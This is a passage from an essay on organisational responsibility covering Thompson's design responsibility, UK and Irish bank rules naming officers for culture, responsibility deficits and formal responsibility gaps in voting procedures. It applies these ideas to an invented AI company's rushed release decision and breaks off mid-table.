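Investigators can discover a harmful bonus scheme or a missing route for warnings without blaming anyone, but somebody still has to correct these defects. Dennis Thompson thinks an organisation should decide in advance who has this duty, which he calls design responsibility. Whoever holds it monitors the organisation's structure and changes it, or recommends changes, when it could lead to serious harm. If they neglect this duty, it is clear who is to blame for the neglect, even if many people contributed to the disaster that followed.

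Financial regulators in the UK and Ireland have applied a similar idea to culture. Unlike the nuclear standards, their rules require many firms to name the individuals who answer for it.

### From blame for a disaster to a duty over the structure

Thompson first pursues individual blame as far as he can, then turns to design responsibility. Investigators can find more people at fault than they usually do, but each person's mistake may still seem small compared with an oil spill or a financial crisis. It can then be more useful to ask who could have changed the structure that made those mistakes likely.

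Blaming the original designers runs into the same difficulty, because an organisation's structure results from many decisions over many years, and some of the people who made them have left. Thompson therefore makes the duty forward-looking. After a failure, investigators should work out which mistakes came from the structure and which from individuals, and the organisation should then appoint a person or group to oversee the structure.

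According to Thompson, this takes new posts or bodies, not just an extra line in existing job descriptions. That seems right, since a head of product who also had to monitor the release process would probably attend to the next product first. New posts can help with the problem of many hands even though they add people, because the new people have one precisely defined task and cannot each suppose that it belongs to someone else.

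### Why good overseers are hard to find

Overseers should be independent and knowledgeable. Thompson derives both requirements from the usual excuses for failure. An overseer whose job or income depends on the people under scrutiny may act under pressure, and one who knows little about the organisation may fail through ignorance. An overseer who is both independent and knowledgeable can fairly be blamed for missing a serious defect.

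Overseers who know an organisation well are often less independent of it. They need to recognise patterns that have not yet caused harm, and people mostly learn to do this by working in the organisation for years. They also learn from friends there who tell them things that never reach an official report. Those friendships make it harder to criticise the organisation. An outsider can criticise it freely but may not know where to look for problems.

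### Deepwater Horizon and conflicting tasks

The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 workers and releasing nearly five million barrels of oil. Managers had approved riskier pipes and casings than BP's own standards allowed. The spill response plan included measures to protect walruses, which do not live in the Gulf. When the rig exploded, the workers did not know who was in charge.

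Thompson thinks officials at the Minerals Management Service, the main government agency overseeing the drilling, may have been as responsible as many people at BP. They granted exceptions and overlooked violations, and some had corrupt relationships with the industry. But the agency's design was also at fault, because it had to both encourage drilling and make sure it was safe. Even honest officials would probably have put the first task ahead of the second. The government later split the agency into three, which fits Thompson's advice to give conflicting tasks to different bodies.

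Splitting the agency did not make its experts more independent. People who know enough to regulate drilling tend to share the background and outlook of the people they regulate. Thompson therefore also supports a citizens' advisory council, like one set up in Alaska after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. Its members would know less about wells but would be more willing to challenge the experts. Neither body would oversee the other, and rules would determine which takes priority when they disagree.

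This arrangement brings in both qualities without requiring one person to have both. Its weakness is that a council can only advise. If the regulator ignores good advice, the public is no safer even though the council has done its job, so somebody with the power to act still has to answer for the result.

### Who oversees the overseers?

If every overseer needs an overseer, the chain never ends. Thompson considers this problem using the example of credit-rating agencies such as Moody's, which assess how risky securities are. Before the financial crisis, they gave their highest ratings to some very risky securities built from mortgages that some of their own analysts knew were nearly worthless. The banks that sold the securities also paid for the ratings, so an agency that gave poor ratings could expect to lose clients. These ratings brought in nearly half of Moody's revenue in the year before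 the collapse.

The rating agencies were already overseers of a kind, since investors relied on them to check what banks were selling. In 2006 the US Congress gave another overseer, the Securities and Exchange Commission, more authority over the agencies but prohibited it from examining the substance of their ratings. After the crisis, Congress added an office with the power to fine the agencies, though the banks still chose and paid them.

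Thompson prefers a proposal that the Senate adopted but Congress dropped from the final law. An independent board of investors and others in the industry would have chosen an agency to rate each new issue of these securities, based on the agency's competence and past performance. The bank would have paid the agency regardless of the rating. The board would not have checked the ratings, so it would not have repeated the agencies' work.

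This does not fully answer the question, because board members could also favour their friends. But outsiders can check whether a board keeps choosing agencies with bad records much more easily than they can check the rating of a complicated security. The chain of overseers can reasonably stop once the remaining task is simple and public enough for outsiders to judge.

### Bank rules that name people for culture

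The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime began in 2016 in response to the financial crisis. It requires banks to get a regulator's approval for the people in their most senior posts and to record what each of them answers for. One aim of the regime, according to the Bank of England's *Strengthening accountability*, is to support a change in culture at all levels of a firm.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, lists "prescribed responsibilities" that a bank must allocate, two of which concern culture. In the PRA Rulebook, PR I is the duty to lead the whole board in developing the firm's culture, and PR H is the duty to oversee how the firm adopts that culture in day-to-day management. The Central Bank of Ireland's *S.I. No. 147/2024* (2024) has almost the same pair, PR4 and PR5, and adds that the firm's culture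 includes diversity and inclusion.

| | Leading the board's work on culture | Overseeing culture in daily management |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the duty | PR I in the UK, PR4 in Ireland | PR H in the UK, PR5 in Ireland |
| Who may hold it in the UK | The board's chair, the senior independent director or the chair of a main board committee | An approved senior manager, with a few exceptions |
| Who may hold it in Ireland | A non-executive director, including the chair | Someone in a senior post that needs the central bank's approval |

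The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Strengthening individual accountability in banking* (2026) explains that the two UK duties are meant to make the chair and the chief executive lead on culture. A large banking group may give these duties to the chair and chief executive of the whole group.

UK banks with assets of £250 million or less, credit unions and the UK branches of foreign banks have shorter lists of responsibilities that omit these two. Ireland keeps the duty to lead the board's work on culture even for investment firms that its regulator classes as low-impact. Irish non-executives have had this duty only since 1 July 2025, as McCann FitzGerald's *Individual Accountability* notes, a year after most of the Irish rules took effect.

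These duties concern a bank's culture in general, and the UK regulator mostly uses "safety" to mean that the bank should not fail. The rules are therefore not a direct model for preventing oil spills or harm from AI. They do show that a regulator can make a named person responsible for something as intangible as culture.

### Can several people share the duty?

UK banks may allocate a responsibility to "one or more persons", which seems to bring back the problem of many hands. The Prudential Regulation Authority limits this problem by allowing managers to share a responsibility but not split it, so each is accountable for all of it. The bank must record the responsibility identically for each manager, but can add a note on how they divide the work.

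The regulator gives the example of a banking division with two equal heads, one focused on shares and the other on bonds and currencies. Both answer for the whole division. If someone breaks a rule on the shares side, the regulator may consider each head's focus in deciding whether that head did enough. Neither can claim to be only half responsible, which is close to Ludwig's view that one person's blame does not reduce another's.

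Ireland is stricter. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Guidance on the Individual Accountability Framework* (2023), whose part on these duties was still a draft, allows people to share a prescribed responsibility only if they share the post itself, as in a job-share. Otherwise, one person must hold it. This should be the most senior individual responsible for the area, with the appropriate authority. That person can delegate tasks but remains ultimately responsible.

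The Irish rule seems better for culture, because two executives who share a duty may each leave the hard conversations to the other, even if both are fully accountable on paper.

### What counts as reasonable steps

Under the duty that UK law attaches to these posts, the Prudential Regulation Authority can find a named person guilty of misconduct only if four conditions are met, so that person does not have to answer for every failure of a bank's culture.

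1. The person was a senior manager.
2. The firm broke a relevant legal or regulatory requirement.
3. The person was responsible for managing an activity in which this happened.
4. The person did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop it.

The regulator has to prove all this, and says it does not intend to judge people with hindsight. It considers what the manager knew or ought to have known, how long they had been in the post and what else they could have done. Philosophers ask much the same questions about knowledge and control when they discuss blame.

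Reasonable steps can include reviewing the business on taking up the post, questioning the information staff supply, following up concerns and giving enough resources to the people who control risk. A chief executive who did these things and was deceived anyway would have a good defence. The Irish duty is similar, and also requires managers to take reasonable steps to stop a breach from continuing.

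The test makes the legal duty narrower than its name suggests. A bank can have a terrible culture for years without its chair or chief executive being guilty under this test, if nobody can show that the bank broke a rule. The third condition may also be hard to meet. When a trader breaks a rule, the head of trading plainly managed the activity, but it is less clear that the person overseeing culture did. The regulator can also act against managers who break its conduct rules or are knowingly involved in the firm's breach.

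### How the named person's duty fits with the board's

The Prudential Regulation Authority expects the whole board to establish a culture that supports compliance with its rules. The individual duty is to lead this work. A chair who never puts culture on the agenda has failed in that duty. But if the chair presents evidence of a serious problem and the other directors refuse to act, they bear most of the blame.

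Senior managers also answer for their contributions to collective decisions, so far as those contributions fall within their responsibilities. The regulator might act against a chair who had serious concerns about an overbearing chief executive and never raised them with the board or the regulators. But if executives gave the board misleading information to win approval for a risky strategy, the regulator would look at the executives first.

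The two UK duties meet Thompson's standards fairly well. A chief executive knows the business but is not independent of it. The chair, who must be a different person, is further from daily decisions but knows less about the business. To help chairs stay informed, the regulator expects them to talk regularly with the heads of the board's committees outside meetings, and the bank must give the chair's office adequate resources. If the bank has a senior independent director, that director assesses whether the chair has fulfilled these duties. The regulator supervises all of them, so final oversight rests with a public body.

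The rules fall short of Thompson's proposal in one respect, because they add duties to existing posts. The Law Society of Ireland's *Bosses must drive accountability culture, says Central Bank* reports the regulator's assurance that firms would not have to create new roles. This makes the rules cheaper and gives the duties to people with real power. But those people are already busy, and a chief executive's main task of making the bank profitable may conflict with looking after its culture.

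### The UK rules are changing

In April 2026, the first stage of a UK reform relaxed several procedures but kept both culture duties in the updated guidance for banks. Under the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Review of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SM&CR)* (2026), for example, firms now have up to six months to submit an updated record of a manager's responsibilities. The regulator did not change its guidance on reasonable steps.

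A second stage of reform could change more. Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA and PRA finalise rules on SMCR Phase 1 reforms* (2026) reports that the Treasury has proposed reducing the number of senior managers in the regime and removing detailed legal requirements about how firms record managers' responsibilities. The government and regulators want to halve the regime's burden while keeping individual accountability, but HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026) says that further cuts depend on new legislation.

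The culture duties are in the regulator's own rules, so it could probably change them without waiting for Parliament. Two respondents to its consultation asked it to review the list of prescribed responsibilities, and it has promised to consider such comments in the second stage.

### Aviation's accountable executive

Under the international aviation standard Annex 19, an airline must name an accountable executive who answers for its safety management system, whatever other functions that person has. This responsibility is for the system, which includes identifying hazards, assessing risks and checking whether precautions work, and not for the airline's culture. In the United States, Part 5 of the federal aviation regulations requires the accountable executive to have final authority over operations and to control the money and staff those operations need. In practice, the accountable executive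 is often the chief executive.

This rule is more concrete than the banks' culture duties, because an inspector can check whether an airline has a working system for reporting hazards and whether the executive funds it. The requirement to control money and staff would also suit any named officer, since nobody can fairly answer for understaffing they had no power to correct. But the accountable executive may also have to keep the airline profitable, so the rule does not provide the independence Thompson wants. An airline could also have an impressive reporting system that its staff are afraid to use, which is a reason to have a named officer answer for culture as well.

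### Would a named officer become a scapegoat?

A named officer is convenient to dismiss after an accident. Dekker and Leveson fear that the company could then claim to have dealt with the problem and leave its staffing and bonuses as they were.

Good rules make scapegoating harder by requiring that the named person have real power. A UK bank cannot give its culture duties to a junior compliance officer, and the Central Bank of Ireland warns firms against giving one person more responsibilities than they have the time and resources to carry out. The test of reasonable steps also protects someone who reported a problem and pressed for a remedy. It cannot stop a board from dismissing that person to quiet press criticism, but boards already do this without any such rule, and a written record of who had which duties may help the person show that the fault lay elsewhere.

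The risk is greatest when a company appoints a "head of culture" with no budget and no access to the board. Appointing nobody would be better, because such an appointment would make it look as if someone were responsible for fixing the problem.

### Would the duty become paperwork?

UK banks must keep a statement of responsibilities for each senior manager and a map of how the whole firm is managed. The Prudential Regulation Authority suggests up to 300 words on each responsibility. It says the statements should be "more than a tick-box allocation" and should not read like generic job descriptions.

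The legal test adds to the danger, because the regulator may look at minutes and emails to decide whether a manager took reasonable steps. That gives a cautious manager a reason to produce plenty of both. An executive could commission a culture survey every year and file the results without changing anything.

This is a good objection to careless enforcement, but not to naming an officer. Much of the burden that firms complain about comes from approvals, yearly fitness checks and criminal-record checks, and a company could name an officer for culture without any of these. A regulator can also ask what the officer changed after a bad survey. If the officer changed nothing, the filed survey is evidence that the officer knew about the problem.

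### Would everyone else stop caring?

The rules of the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority give this worry some support, since the regulator evidently does not think that naming one manager is always enough. It normally wants a bank to give each responsibility to the manager most closely linked to it. But large UK banks must also separate everyday banking from riskier investment business, which is called ring-fencing. The regulator wants banks to give this duty to most or all of their senior managers, so that key decision-makers throughout the bank have an incentive to comply.

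The regulator responded by giving each manager a duty for ring-fencing in their own area, rather than making it everybody's job in general. A company could treat culture the same way, with one person answering for the whole and each manager for their own part. This would combine a named officer with the personal accountability for managers that the IAEA's draft guide recommends. Research on how naming someone affects conduct could test whether people would still leave the work to the named officer.

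### What should the AI company have done?

In the invented case, nobody at the AI company appears to have had the duty to monitor how it decided on releases. Supporters of design responsibility would see this as a serious failure that came before the vote. They would say someone should have noticed that the committee could approve a model after a quarter of the planned testing, that an engineer's warning could depend on one line manager, and that the bonus rewarded speed.

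Nobody can be blamed for neglecting a post that did not exist, but the board could have created one and changed the bonus. If the directors knew or should have known about these defects, they are to blame for not fixing them. The committee members are still to blame for their votes.

The chief executive should answer for how the company treats safety from day to day, because nobody else has enough power over its staff and budgets. But the chief executive also holds three of the seven votes on releases and should not be the only person checking whether the process works. The head of safety knows enough to do that checking, but also votes on releases and would be checking some of their own decisions.

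The best arrangement would add a separate overseer with no vote, no bonus tied to release dates and direct access to the engineers and the board. The overseer would check that each safety test ran for the planned time, or that someone had given a good reason for shortening it, and that warnings reached the committee. They would not repeat the tests. A non-executive director should lead the board's own work on culture. The PRA Rulebook also requires banks to name non-executives to oversee pay policy and the procedures that protect staff who raise concerns. Under similar rules, one identifiable director would have had to answer for the bonus, and one for whether the engineer had a safe way to bypass the line manager.

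With such an overseer, it would be easier to say who was to blame. An overseer who never asked why the test had lasted only a week would be to blame for not asking, despite having no vote. If the overseer had asked, received no good answer and told the board before the release, the directors would have had to explain why they allowed it.

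## Whether any blame is left over once every member has been judged

Collectivists and individualists can agree on how much blame each person in a company deserves and still disagree on whether the company itself is to blame. Suppose investigators have judged each member fairly, and the blame they found seems too small for the harm. A collectivist can say that the organisation bears the rest. An individualist has to reply that the investigators missed something or that there is no further blame to assign.

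### Pettit's argument from the deficit

An organisation can do grave harm that it could have avoided, even though each member has an excuse or is only slightly at fault. The members' faults together then fall short of the blame the harm seems to call for. Philip Pettit called this shortfall a "deficit in the accounting books", a phrase András Szigeti quotes in *Are individualist accounts of collective responsibility morally deficient?*

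*The Phantom Menace of the Responsibility Deficit* divides Pettit's argument into two steps. The first is that companies are fit to be held responsible because they are group agents of the right kind, and the second is that we should therefore hold them responsible. Pettit warned that exempting them would invite abuses, because sometimes nobody would have to answer for what a group did.

The legal scholar Erin Miller (2021), in *With group power comes great (individual) responsibility*, gives an invented example of an apparent deficit. A dozen pilots bomb an enemy town that contains a military stronghold. The planners expected each aircraft to carry a third of a full load, but because of a typing error they all take off with full loads. The officer who should have checked the order has suddenly fallen ill. Standing orders require the pilots to drop everything they carry, fog hides the damage,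 and the enemy has jammed their radios. Thousands of civilians die. The typist made a small mistake, and perhaps nobody else made any.

The comparison with bookkeeping works only if a harm calls for a fixed amount of blame. That is doubtful even when only one person is involved. A driver who glances at the radio for a second and kills a cyclist has been only slightly careless, yet nobody concludes that someone else must also be to blame. And if Ludwig is right that ten killers can each bear full blame for one death, there is no fixed total for the members' blame to fall short of.

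A collectivist can answer that organisational disasters are often less a matter of bad luck than the driver's glance was. They result from a rule or habit that made a lapse of this kind likely, and the rule or habit seems to be a fault in its own right. The disagreement is then about whose fault it is.

### Could it be that nobody is responsible?

Miller cites Manuel Velasquez as replying that nobody is responsible in such cases. In *Debunking Corporate Moral Responsibility*, Velasquez (2003) argues that an organisation's members are always causally responsible for what it does, and that people who attribute intentions to a company are only speaking as if it had them. Velasquez also thinks that a core argument for treating companies as separate moral agents rests on an elementary mistake about wholes and parts. Something can be true of a group but of none of its members without the group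 being a separate agent, as when a crowd disperses.

In Szigeti's version of the individualist reply, we hold individuals responsible for a harm if it results from their culpable wrongdoing. If it does not, no one is to blame, though someone may still have to help the victims.

This position is coherent and may be right about the bombing. It is less satisfying for the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, where the trouble was that many people had behaved somewhat badly, not that everyone had behaved well and been unlucky. In his reply, Velasquez does not say how badly they behaved, so an individualist needs an account of what people in organisations owe to others.

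*The Phantom Menace of the Responsibility Deficit* accepts that companies can bear moral responsibility but argues that we should not assign it to them, because doing so conflicts with the basic values of a liberal society and achieves nothing desirable that we could not achieve without it. The second reason has some force, since a company can owe compensation without being to blame, much as an insurer pays for a crash that none of its staff caused.

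### Caretaker responsibility

Erin Miller thinks most apparent deficits disappear once we recognise that people have more demanding duties when they act as part of a group. A car owner who buys one replacement part can ignore a one-in-a-million chance that it will fail dangerously. A manufacturer that buys a million of them has about a 63% chance of getting at least one that fails dangerously. Someone choosing parts for the manufacturer therefore has to investigate a risk that the car owner may ignore.

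People who have enough knowledge and authority to shape a group's rules also have what Miller calls caretaker responsibility. They must do what can reasonably be expected of someone in their position to make the group's conduct sensitive to moral concerns. Their responsibility resembles that of parents and dog owners, who answer for how they train and restrain a child or animal that cannot be relied on to take moral care by itself.

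Miller applies this to an invented car company. Three engineers review a cheaper ignition switch. One thinks it is unsafe, another has doubts, and the senior engineer insists it is safe. Company policy requires them to vote and issue a single report, which the senior engineer writes. The board, which has to defer to the executive presenting the report, approves the switch by nine votes to one and later triples production. Employees share doubts that never reach the board, and six drivers die.

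The senior engineer did not reconsider despite serious doubts among colleagues, and the other two did not press their concerns outside the formal process. The people who designed that process allowed no dissenting report and no appeal, and others knowingly kept it going. Miller blames all of them to some extent, although everyone seems at first to have followed the rules. In a variation, the engineer who thought the switch unsafe keeps protesting, writes to the directors and is demoted for it. She deserves no blame, and Miller objects to any theory that would give her a share of the company's.

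This duty resembles Thompson's design responsibility, but Thompson wants organisations to appoint someone to it, whereas Miller's caretakers already have it because of their position. If nobody is watching over the structure, someone who should have seen the need may be at fault.

Miller also argues that holding the collective responsible motivates nobody in particular to reform it. Passing its blame on to all the members either burdens innocent people unfairly or blames them too lightly to motivate them. This is a problem for collectivists who divide the group's blame among its members, which List does not do. He can say that the company should pay and reform, and that its managers have a duty to make sure it does.

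A more serious worry is that an individualist could close any gap by raising the standard of care until somebody fails to meet it. Miller limits this by expecting of people only what was reasonable in their position. The first air crash caused by an unexpected combination of events may be excusable, but if the same combination causes another, even at a different airline, somebody has probably been careless. Miller's claim therefore covers most deficits but not all of them.

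List mentions the idea that a morality is "harmonious" if people who all follow it are guaranteed to produce the best outcome open to them. This idea gives a principled reason to raise the accepted standard somewhat, because if everyone in a company can meet it while the company does avoidable harm, the standard may be too low.

### Two factories and a river

Formal work on voting and decision procedures makes some of these disputes more precise. Most of it starts from the principle that people are responsible only if they could have done otherwise. In *Higher-Order Responsibility*, Jiang and Naumov interpret this strictly, so that a party is responsible for a bad outcome only if it could have prevented that outcome whatever the others did. There is a responsibility gap if the bad outcome occurs and nobody meets this condition.

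In their example, adapted from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, two factories stand beside a river where 15 kg of a pollutant will kill the fish. If factory A has 20 kg and factory B has 10 kg, and both dump it all, only A is responsible, because only A could have guaranteed that the fish lived. If each has 10 kg and dumps it, both are responsible, because either could have saved the fish by holding back.

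If each factory has 20 kg, neither can guarantee that the fish live, because the other may dump enough to kill them. The result depends partly on whether the factories choose at the same time or in turn.

| Who dumps 20 kg | Responsible if they choose at the same time | Responsible if B chooses after seeing what A did |
|---|---|---|
| Only A | Nobody | Nobody |
| Only B | Nobody | B |
| Both | Nobody | Nobody |

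When A and B choose in turn, one of the three gaps disappears. If A has held back, B knows that the fish's survival depends on B alone. Right-of-way rules do something similar by establishing which driver has to respond to the other.

For the remaining gaps, Jiang and Naumov introduce second-order responsibility, which is responsibility for the fact that nobody is responsible. Factory A could have held back, and then B would have been responsible if the fish had died. So A has second-order responsibility in both remaining cases. With more factories there can be third-order responsibility and so on. Jiang and Naumov prove that if the parties each act once, in turn and knowing the earlier choices, at least one is always responsible at some order no higher than the number of parties.

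For example, a conference reviewer who fails to review an assigned paper is responsible for that failure. If nobody was assigned to review it, the chair who should have assigned someone has second-order responsibility, which is close to a caretaker's fault.

But this verdict on the factories lets B off too easily. When both dump the pollutant, B knowingly releases enough to kill the fish, yet is not responsible at any order because A had already released enough. B's excuse is the same as Ana's, though slightly stronger because the other party really has acted.

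### How the answer changes with the definition

The clemency procedure in many US states raises the same difficulty. A prisoner escapes execution only if both a board and the governor support the petition. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, suppose that both refuse and the prisoner is innocent. Neither could have guaranteed the prisoner's survival, so under the strict definition neither is responsible. Having them decide in turn does not help, because whoever refuses first settles the matter but could not have secured clemency alone.

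Under another definition, which logicians call "seeing to it", a party is responsible if it did something that guaranteed the outcome. Each refusal guaranteed the execution, so both the board and the governor are responsible.

This definition also has gaps, as the factory example shows. In the table below, both factories simultaneously dump everything they have. The last column gives the result of the NESS test when each factory's dumping is treated as a single act.

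| Pollutant held by A and B | Could have guaranteed survival | Did something that guaranteed death | Necessary element of a sufficient set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kg and 10 kg | A | A | A |
| 10 kg and 10 kg | Both | Neither | Both |
| 20 kg and 20 kg | Neither | Both | Both |

The facts in each row are the same for all three definitions, but one definition produces a gap in the second row, another produces a gap in the third, and the NESS test produces none. A gap in a formal model may therefore be a reason to use a different definition, and does not by itself establish a fact about morality.

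The strict definition can also pick out the wrong person. Naumov's uncle once braked for a yellow light, and a lorry hit his car from behind. If the lorry was too heavy to stop in time, only the uncle could have guaranteed that there was no collision, by driving on, so under the strict definition he alone is responsible. Most people would ask why the lorry driver was following so closely, but the model starts after that choice. Investigators make a similar mistake if they start with a committee's vote and ignore who designed the committee.

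Braham and van Hees, who call gaps "responsibility voids", studied votes in which a group judges several criteria and derives its decision from them. A single voter can rarely guarantee the result of such a vote, so, as Jiang and Naumov explain, Braham and van Hees ask whether a person failed to take the action that would have been most effective in preventing the outcome. Braham and van Hees proved that if a procedure of this kind has no voids, and does not make different people responsible for different aspects of the outcome, it must be a dictatorship, with one person determining the result. A committee that shares its decisions must therefore accept either voids or this division of responsibility.

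Duijf and Van De Putte (2022) analysed similar votes using a definition based on whether each person did their best to avoid the outcome. Naumov and Tao (2025) report in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* that Duijf and Van De Putte identified exactly which of these procedures have no gaps, and that their answer does not refer to dictatorship.

In List's example, three judges vote on three separate grounds, and their votes make a defendant liable although each judge thinks he is not. Nobody voted for liability itself, so a rule that blames people for what they voted for leaves a gap in responsibility. The strict definition also leaves a gap, because any judge could have been outvoted by the other two on every ground.

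If we ask instead about the most effective action, each judge could have changed the verdict, given how the others voted, by voting against all three grounds. By that standard all three judges are responsible, but only because each voted honestly on grounds they accepted. It would be unfair to blame them for that, so the standard removes the formal gap in responsibility without settling the moral question.

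### Gaps, overlaps and dictators

A company might want a procedure in which exactly one person is responsible for every decision, but this can require giving one person the power to settle the decision alone. Naumov and Tao use the strict definition and assume that everyone knows what has happened so far. They prove that a yes-or-no procedure is free of gaps if and only if it is an "elected dictatorship", in which, however the process unfolds, at some point one person can settle the decision either way.

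The dictator may not be obvious. In one published example, a dean can decide a question or pass it to a committee of three, which votes by secret ballot. No committee member can guarantee the result, so none is ever responsible. The dean is always responsible, because he or she could have decided alone. This seems a fair judgement of managers who set up committees to avoid making unpopular decisions.

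A gap in responsibility is sometimes acceptable. To launch certain American nuclear missiles, the president must give the order and two officers must turn their keys at the same time. If the missiles are launched, all three people are responsible, since each could have prevented it. If the missiles are not launched, nobody is responsible, because no one person could have guaranteed a launch. This arrangement is sensible if a wrongful launch is a greater danger than a wrongful failure to launch. Similarly, a company that mainly fears harmful releases can give one person a veto, which makes that person responsible for every release. Nobody needs the power to force a release.

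If several people have vetoes, several are responsible. Naumov and Tao (2025) call this "diffusion of responsibility", meaning that at least two parties are responsible for one outcome. They think it may encourage the separate psychological tendency of the same name, in which people do less because others could act. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* shows that diffusion cannot always be avoided when people decide in turn and each contributes meaningfully. With two parties, ruling it out requires letting one of them decide everything, and with more than two, it requires an elected dictatorship.

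Suppose, for example, that the US Congress passes a bill, the president vetoes it, and Congress fails to override the veto. Both are responsible for the bill's failure, because the president could have signed it and Congress could have overridden the veto.

The result does not cover secret ballots, in which people choose without knowing the other votes. A majority vote by paper ballot can avoid such overlaps without a dictator but, as the dean's committee shows, it does so by leaving no voter responsible. For someone who thinks, like Ludwig, that several people can each be fully to blame, overlap is the lesser problem. It matters mainly in practice, because each party can blame the other.

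A person may have been able to prevent an outcome without knowing how. If Bob draws the short straw, he could have avoided it by picking the other one, but he did not know which was which. Naumov and Tao therefore add that a responsible person must have known how to prevent the outcome. With this condition, a procedure can leave no one responsible even where someone had the power to decide, which is the usual situation in a company whose warnings do not reach the top.

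There is also no simple way to check a large organisation for gaps. Jiang and Naumov prove that, even if everyone acts only once and in a fixed order, testing a procedure for gaps is one of a class of problems that computer scientists expect to have no efficient solution. A company can check a committee of four by hand, but probably not every chain of decisions among thousands of employees.

### What is left to dispute

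Suppose the four members of the AI company's committee had voted in turn, each knowing the earlier votes. On the strict definition, nobody is responsible for the release, whatever the voting order, because the other three always had enough votes to approve it.

Who has second-order responsibility depends entirely on the order in which the members voted. If the chief executive voted first, a vote against would have meant that release needed the votes of all three others, any of whom could then have stopped it, so the chief executive alone has second-order responsibility. If the chief executive voted last, a vote against by any of the others would have left the decision to the chief executive, so the other three have second-order responsibility and the chief executive has none. Yet all four voted for the same release after the same shortened test. It is hard to believe that their blame depends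 on the order in which they voted, so the method is more useful for designing a committee than for judging its members.

List credits Hein Duijf with the point that a gap shows that part of our theory may need revising, but not which part. We could deny that there is a gap, as Velasquez does. We could change the conditions for blaming individuals, as Miller does, or count organisations among those who can be responsible, as Pettit does. We could also combine these responses.

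It is probably rare for a company to be to blame when no individual is even partly to blame. List's conditions require the company to have had at least reasonable access to the relevant information, which it gets through its staff. If its engineers each knew one part of a warning, the company had reasonable access to the whole only if somebody could reasonably have arranged for the parts to be put together. Arranging that would normally have been some caretaker's job.

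A collectivist can still say that the individual faults are too small to account for all the blame. Over twenty years, successive managers might each shorten a safety test slightly, for a decent reason, until it is almost useless. Miller would blame whoever should have compared the current test with the original. If that person's fault was minor, the collectivist will say the company was seriously negligent, while the individualist will say several people were slightly negligent, with a terrible result. No formal definition settles this, because the two sides disagree about whether a pattern of conduct can be worse than the faults of everyone who took part in it.

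Sometimes the people to blame are no longer there to answer for what they did. The managers who shortened the test, for example, may have retired or died. They were still at fault, so there is no deficit in Pettit's sense, but only the company can now apologise, pay the victims and restore the test. Individualists can accept that it should do these things, provided nobody takes this as proof that the company was to blame.

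For the invented AI company, there is little reason to think that any blame is left over after judging the members, since the directors, the committee and the people with authority over the release process were all at fault. If instead the test had run for four weeks, the warnings had reached the committee, and the harm had come from a fault that no available test could detect, Velasquez's answer would be right about the members, and it is hard to see what the company would have done wrong either.

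## How authority and seniority change a person's degree of responsibility

The people in an organisation rarely deserve equal blame for the same harm, whether or not the organisation itself deserves blame. Thompson treats causation as a threshold that only determines whether a person can be responsible for an outcome at all. How responsible they are depends on how far they could have acted differently. A senior post usually gives people more ways to act differently, but it also tends to leave them with less direct knowledge of the facts.

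### What raises or lowers a person's share

The most obvious factor is power over the outcome. A crane operator who could have refused a lift in high wind is more responsible for a resulting accident than a colleague who could only have advised against the lift.

A person's responsibility also depends on what they knew and what they ought to have found out. An inspector who reads a report of a cracked beam and ignores it is more responsible for the beam's collapse than one who never received the report, unless the second inspector's job was to ask for it.

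People with the same power and knowledge can differ in how responsible they are because their posts carry different duties. If a lifeguard and a holidaymaker both see a child struggling in the water and swim well enough to help, the lifeguard is more to blame for doing nothing. Duties also affect which causes we treat as important. Thompson, drawing on the philosopher Joel Feinberg, points out that an oil executive may have contributed less to a disaster than the workers on the rig. If the executive neglected a duty, we can still fairly name that neglect as one of the most important causes.

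The more a person would lose by refusing, the smaller their share of responsibility. Someone who would lose their job has a better excuse than someone who would lose a bonus. *Crimes of Obedience and Conformity in the Workplace* (Hamilton and Sanders, 1995) explains that the law also accepts orders as an excuse more readily than pressure from colleagues. Obeying an order can be a duty, and military law sometimes treats it as a full justification, but nobody has a duty to go along with their colleagues.

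Thompson would hold people responsible for even very large harms that result from a dangerous organisational structure if they knew about it and had the authority to change it. A nurse given confusing instructions can at most avoid one mistake, while a manager who can rewrite them could prevent the same mistake on every shift.

A person's responsibility is not simply the sum of these factors. Someone who knew everything about a danger but could do nothing about it, not even warn anyone, bears no responsibility for the harm. We therefore cannot determine a person's share from their job title alone, though the title is often good evidence of what they could do and were supposed to know.

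### Why authority rises with rank while knowledge falls

Orders become more general towards the top of a hierarchy. In one of Hamilton and Sanders's invented stories, the vice president of a fertiliser company tells a factory manager to save money. In another version, the manager tells a foreman to dump chemical waste in the river. The vice president has power over the whole company but may not know about the river, while the foreman who knows where the waste is going has little power to change the budget.

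Information becomes more general as it moves up the hierarchy. A test engineer sees every odd result, a line manager sees a weekly summary, and a chief executive may see one green or red box for the whole project. This can happen without anyone hiding anything, because a chief executive who read every test result would have no time for other work.

For an executive to be responsible for a mistake, Thompson requires them to foresee only that kind of mistake, not the particular one. Otherwise, the most powerful people would usually have the best excuse. Some kinds of mistake are so common in organisations that any competent official should expect them and take reasonable precautions. A chief executive can also ask questions that a junior employee has no standing to ask, and people have to answer them.

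This argument works only if the kind of mistake is described specifically enough to suggest a precaution. If it is described as loosely as "something going wrong", everyone could have foreseen it, and every executive would be to blame for every accident. "Staff with a bonus for speed may cut tests short" is specific enough, because the company could change the bonus or have someone check the tests.

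Middle managers can be the most exposed, since they are close enough to the work to know what is happening and senior enough to do something about it. *Distributing Responsibility for Wrongdoing Inside Corporate Hierarchies* (1996) notes that the legal system may settle for a middle manager who cannot fully plead either ignorance or obedience, and mentions the proverbial "vice president in charge of going to jail". That may be fair if the manager had both knowledge and power, but it is unfair if prosecutors chose that person only because the case was easier to prove.

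### How the law judges superiors

Two areas of law hold superiors responsible for what happens below them. Under command responsibility, military commanders can be guilty of crimes their troops commit. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, also covers civilian superiors but sets a stricter knowledge requirement for convicting them. In the United States, the responsible corporate officer doctrine can hold corporate officers responsible for violations of some laws that protect public health and welfare. Its leading case is *United States v. Park* (1975).

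| | Military commander | Civilian superior | Corporate officer under *Park* |
|---|---|---|---|
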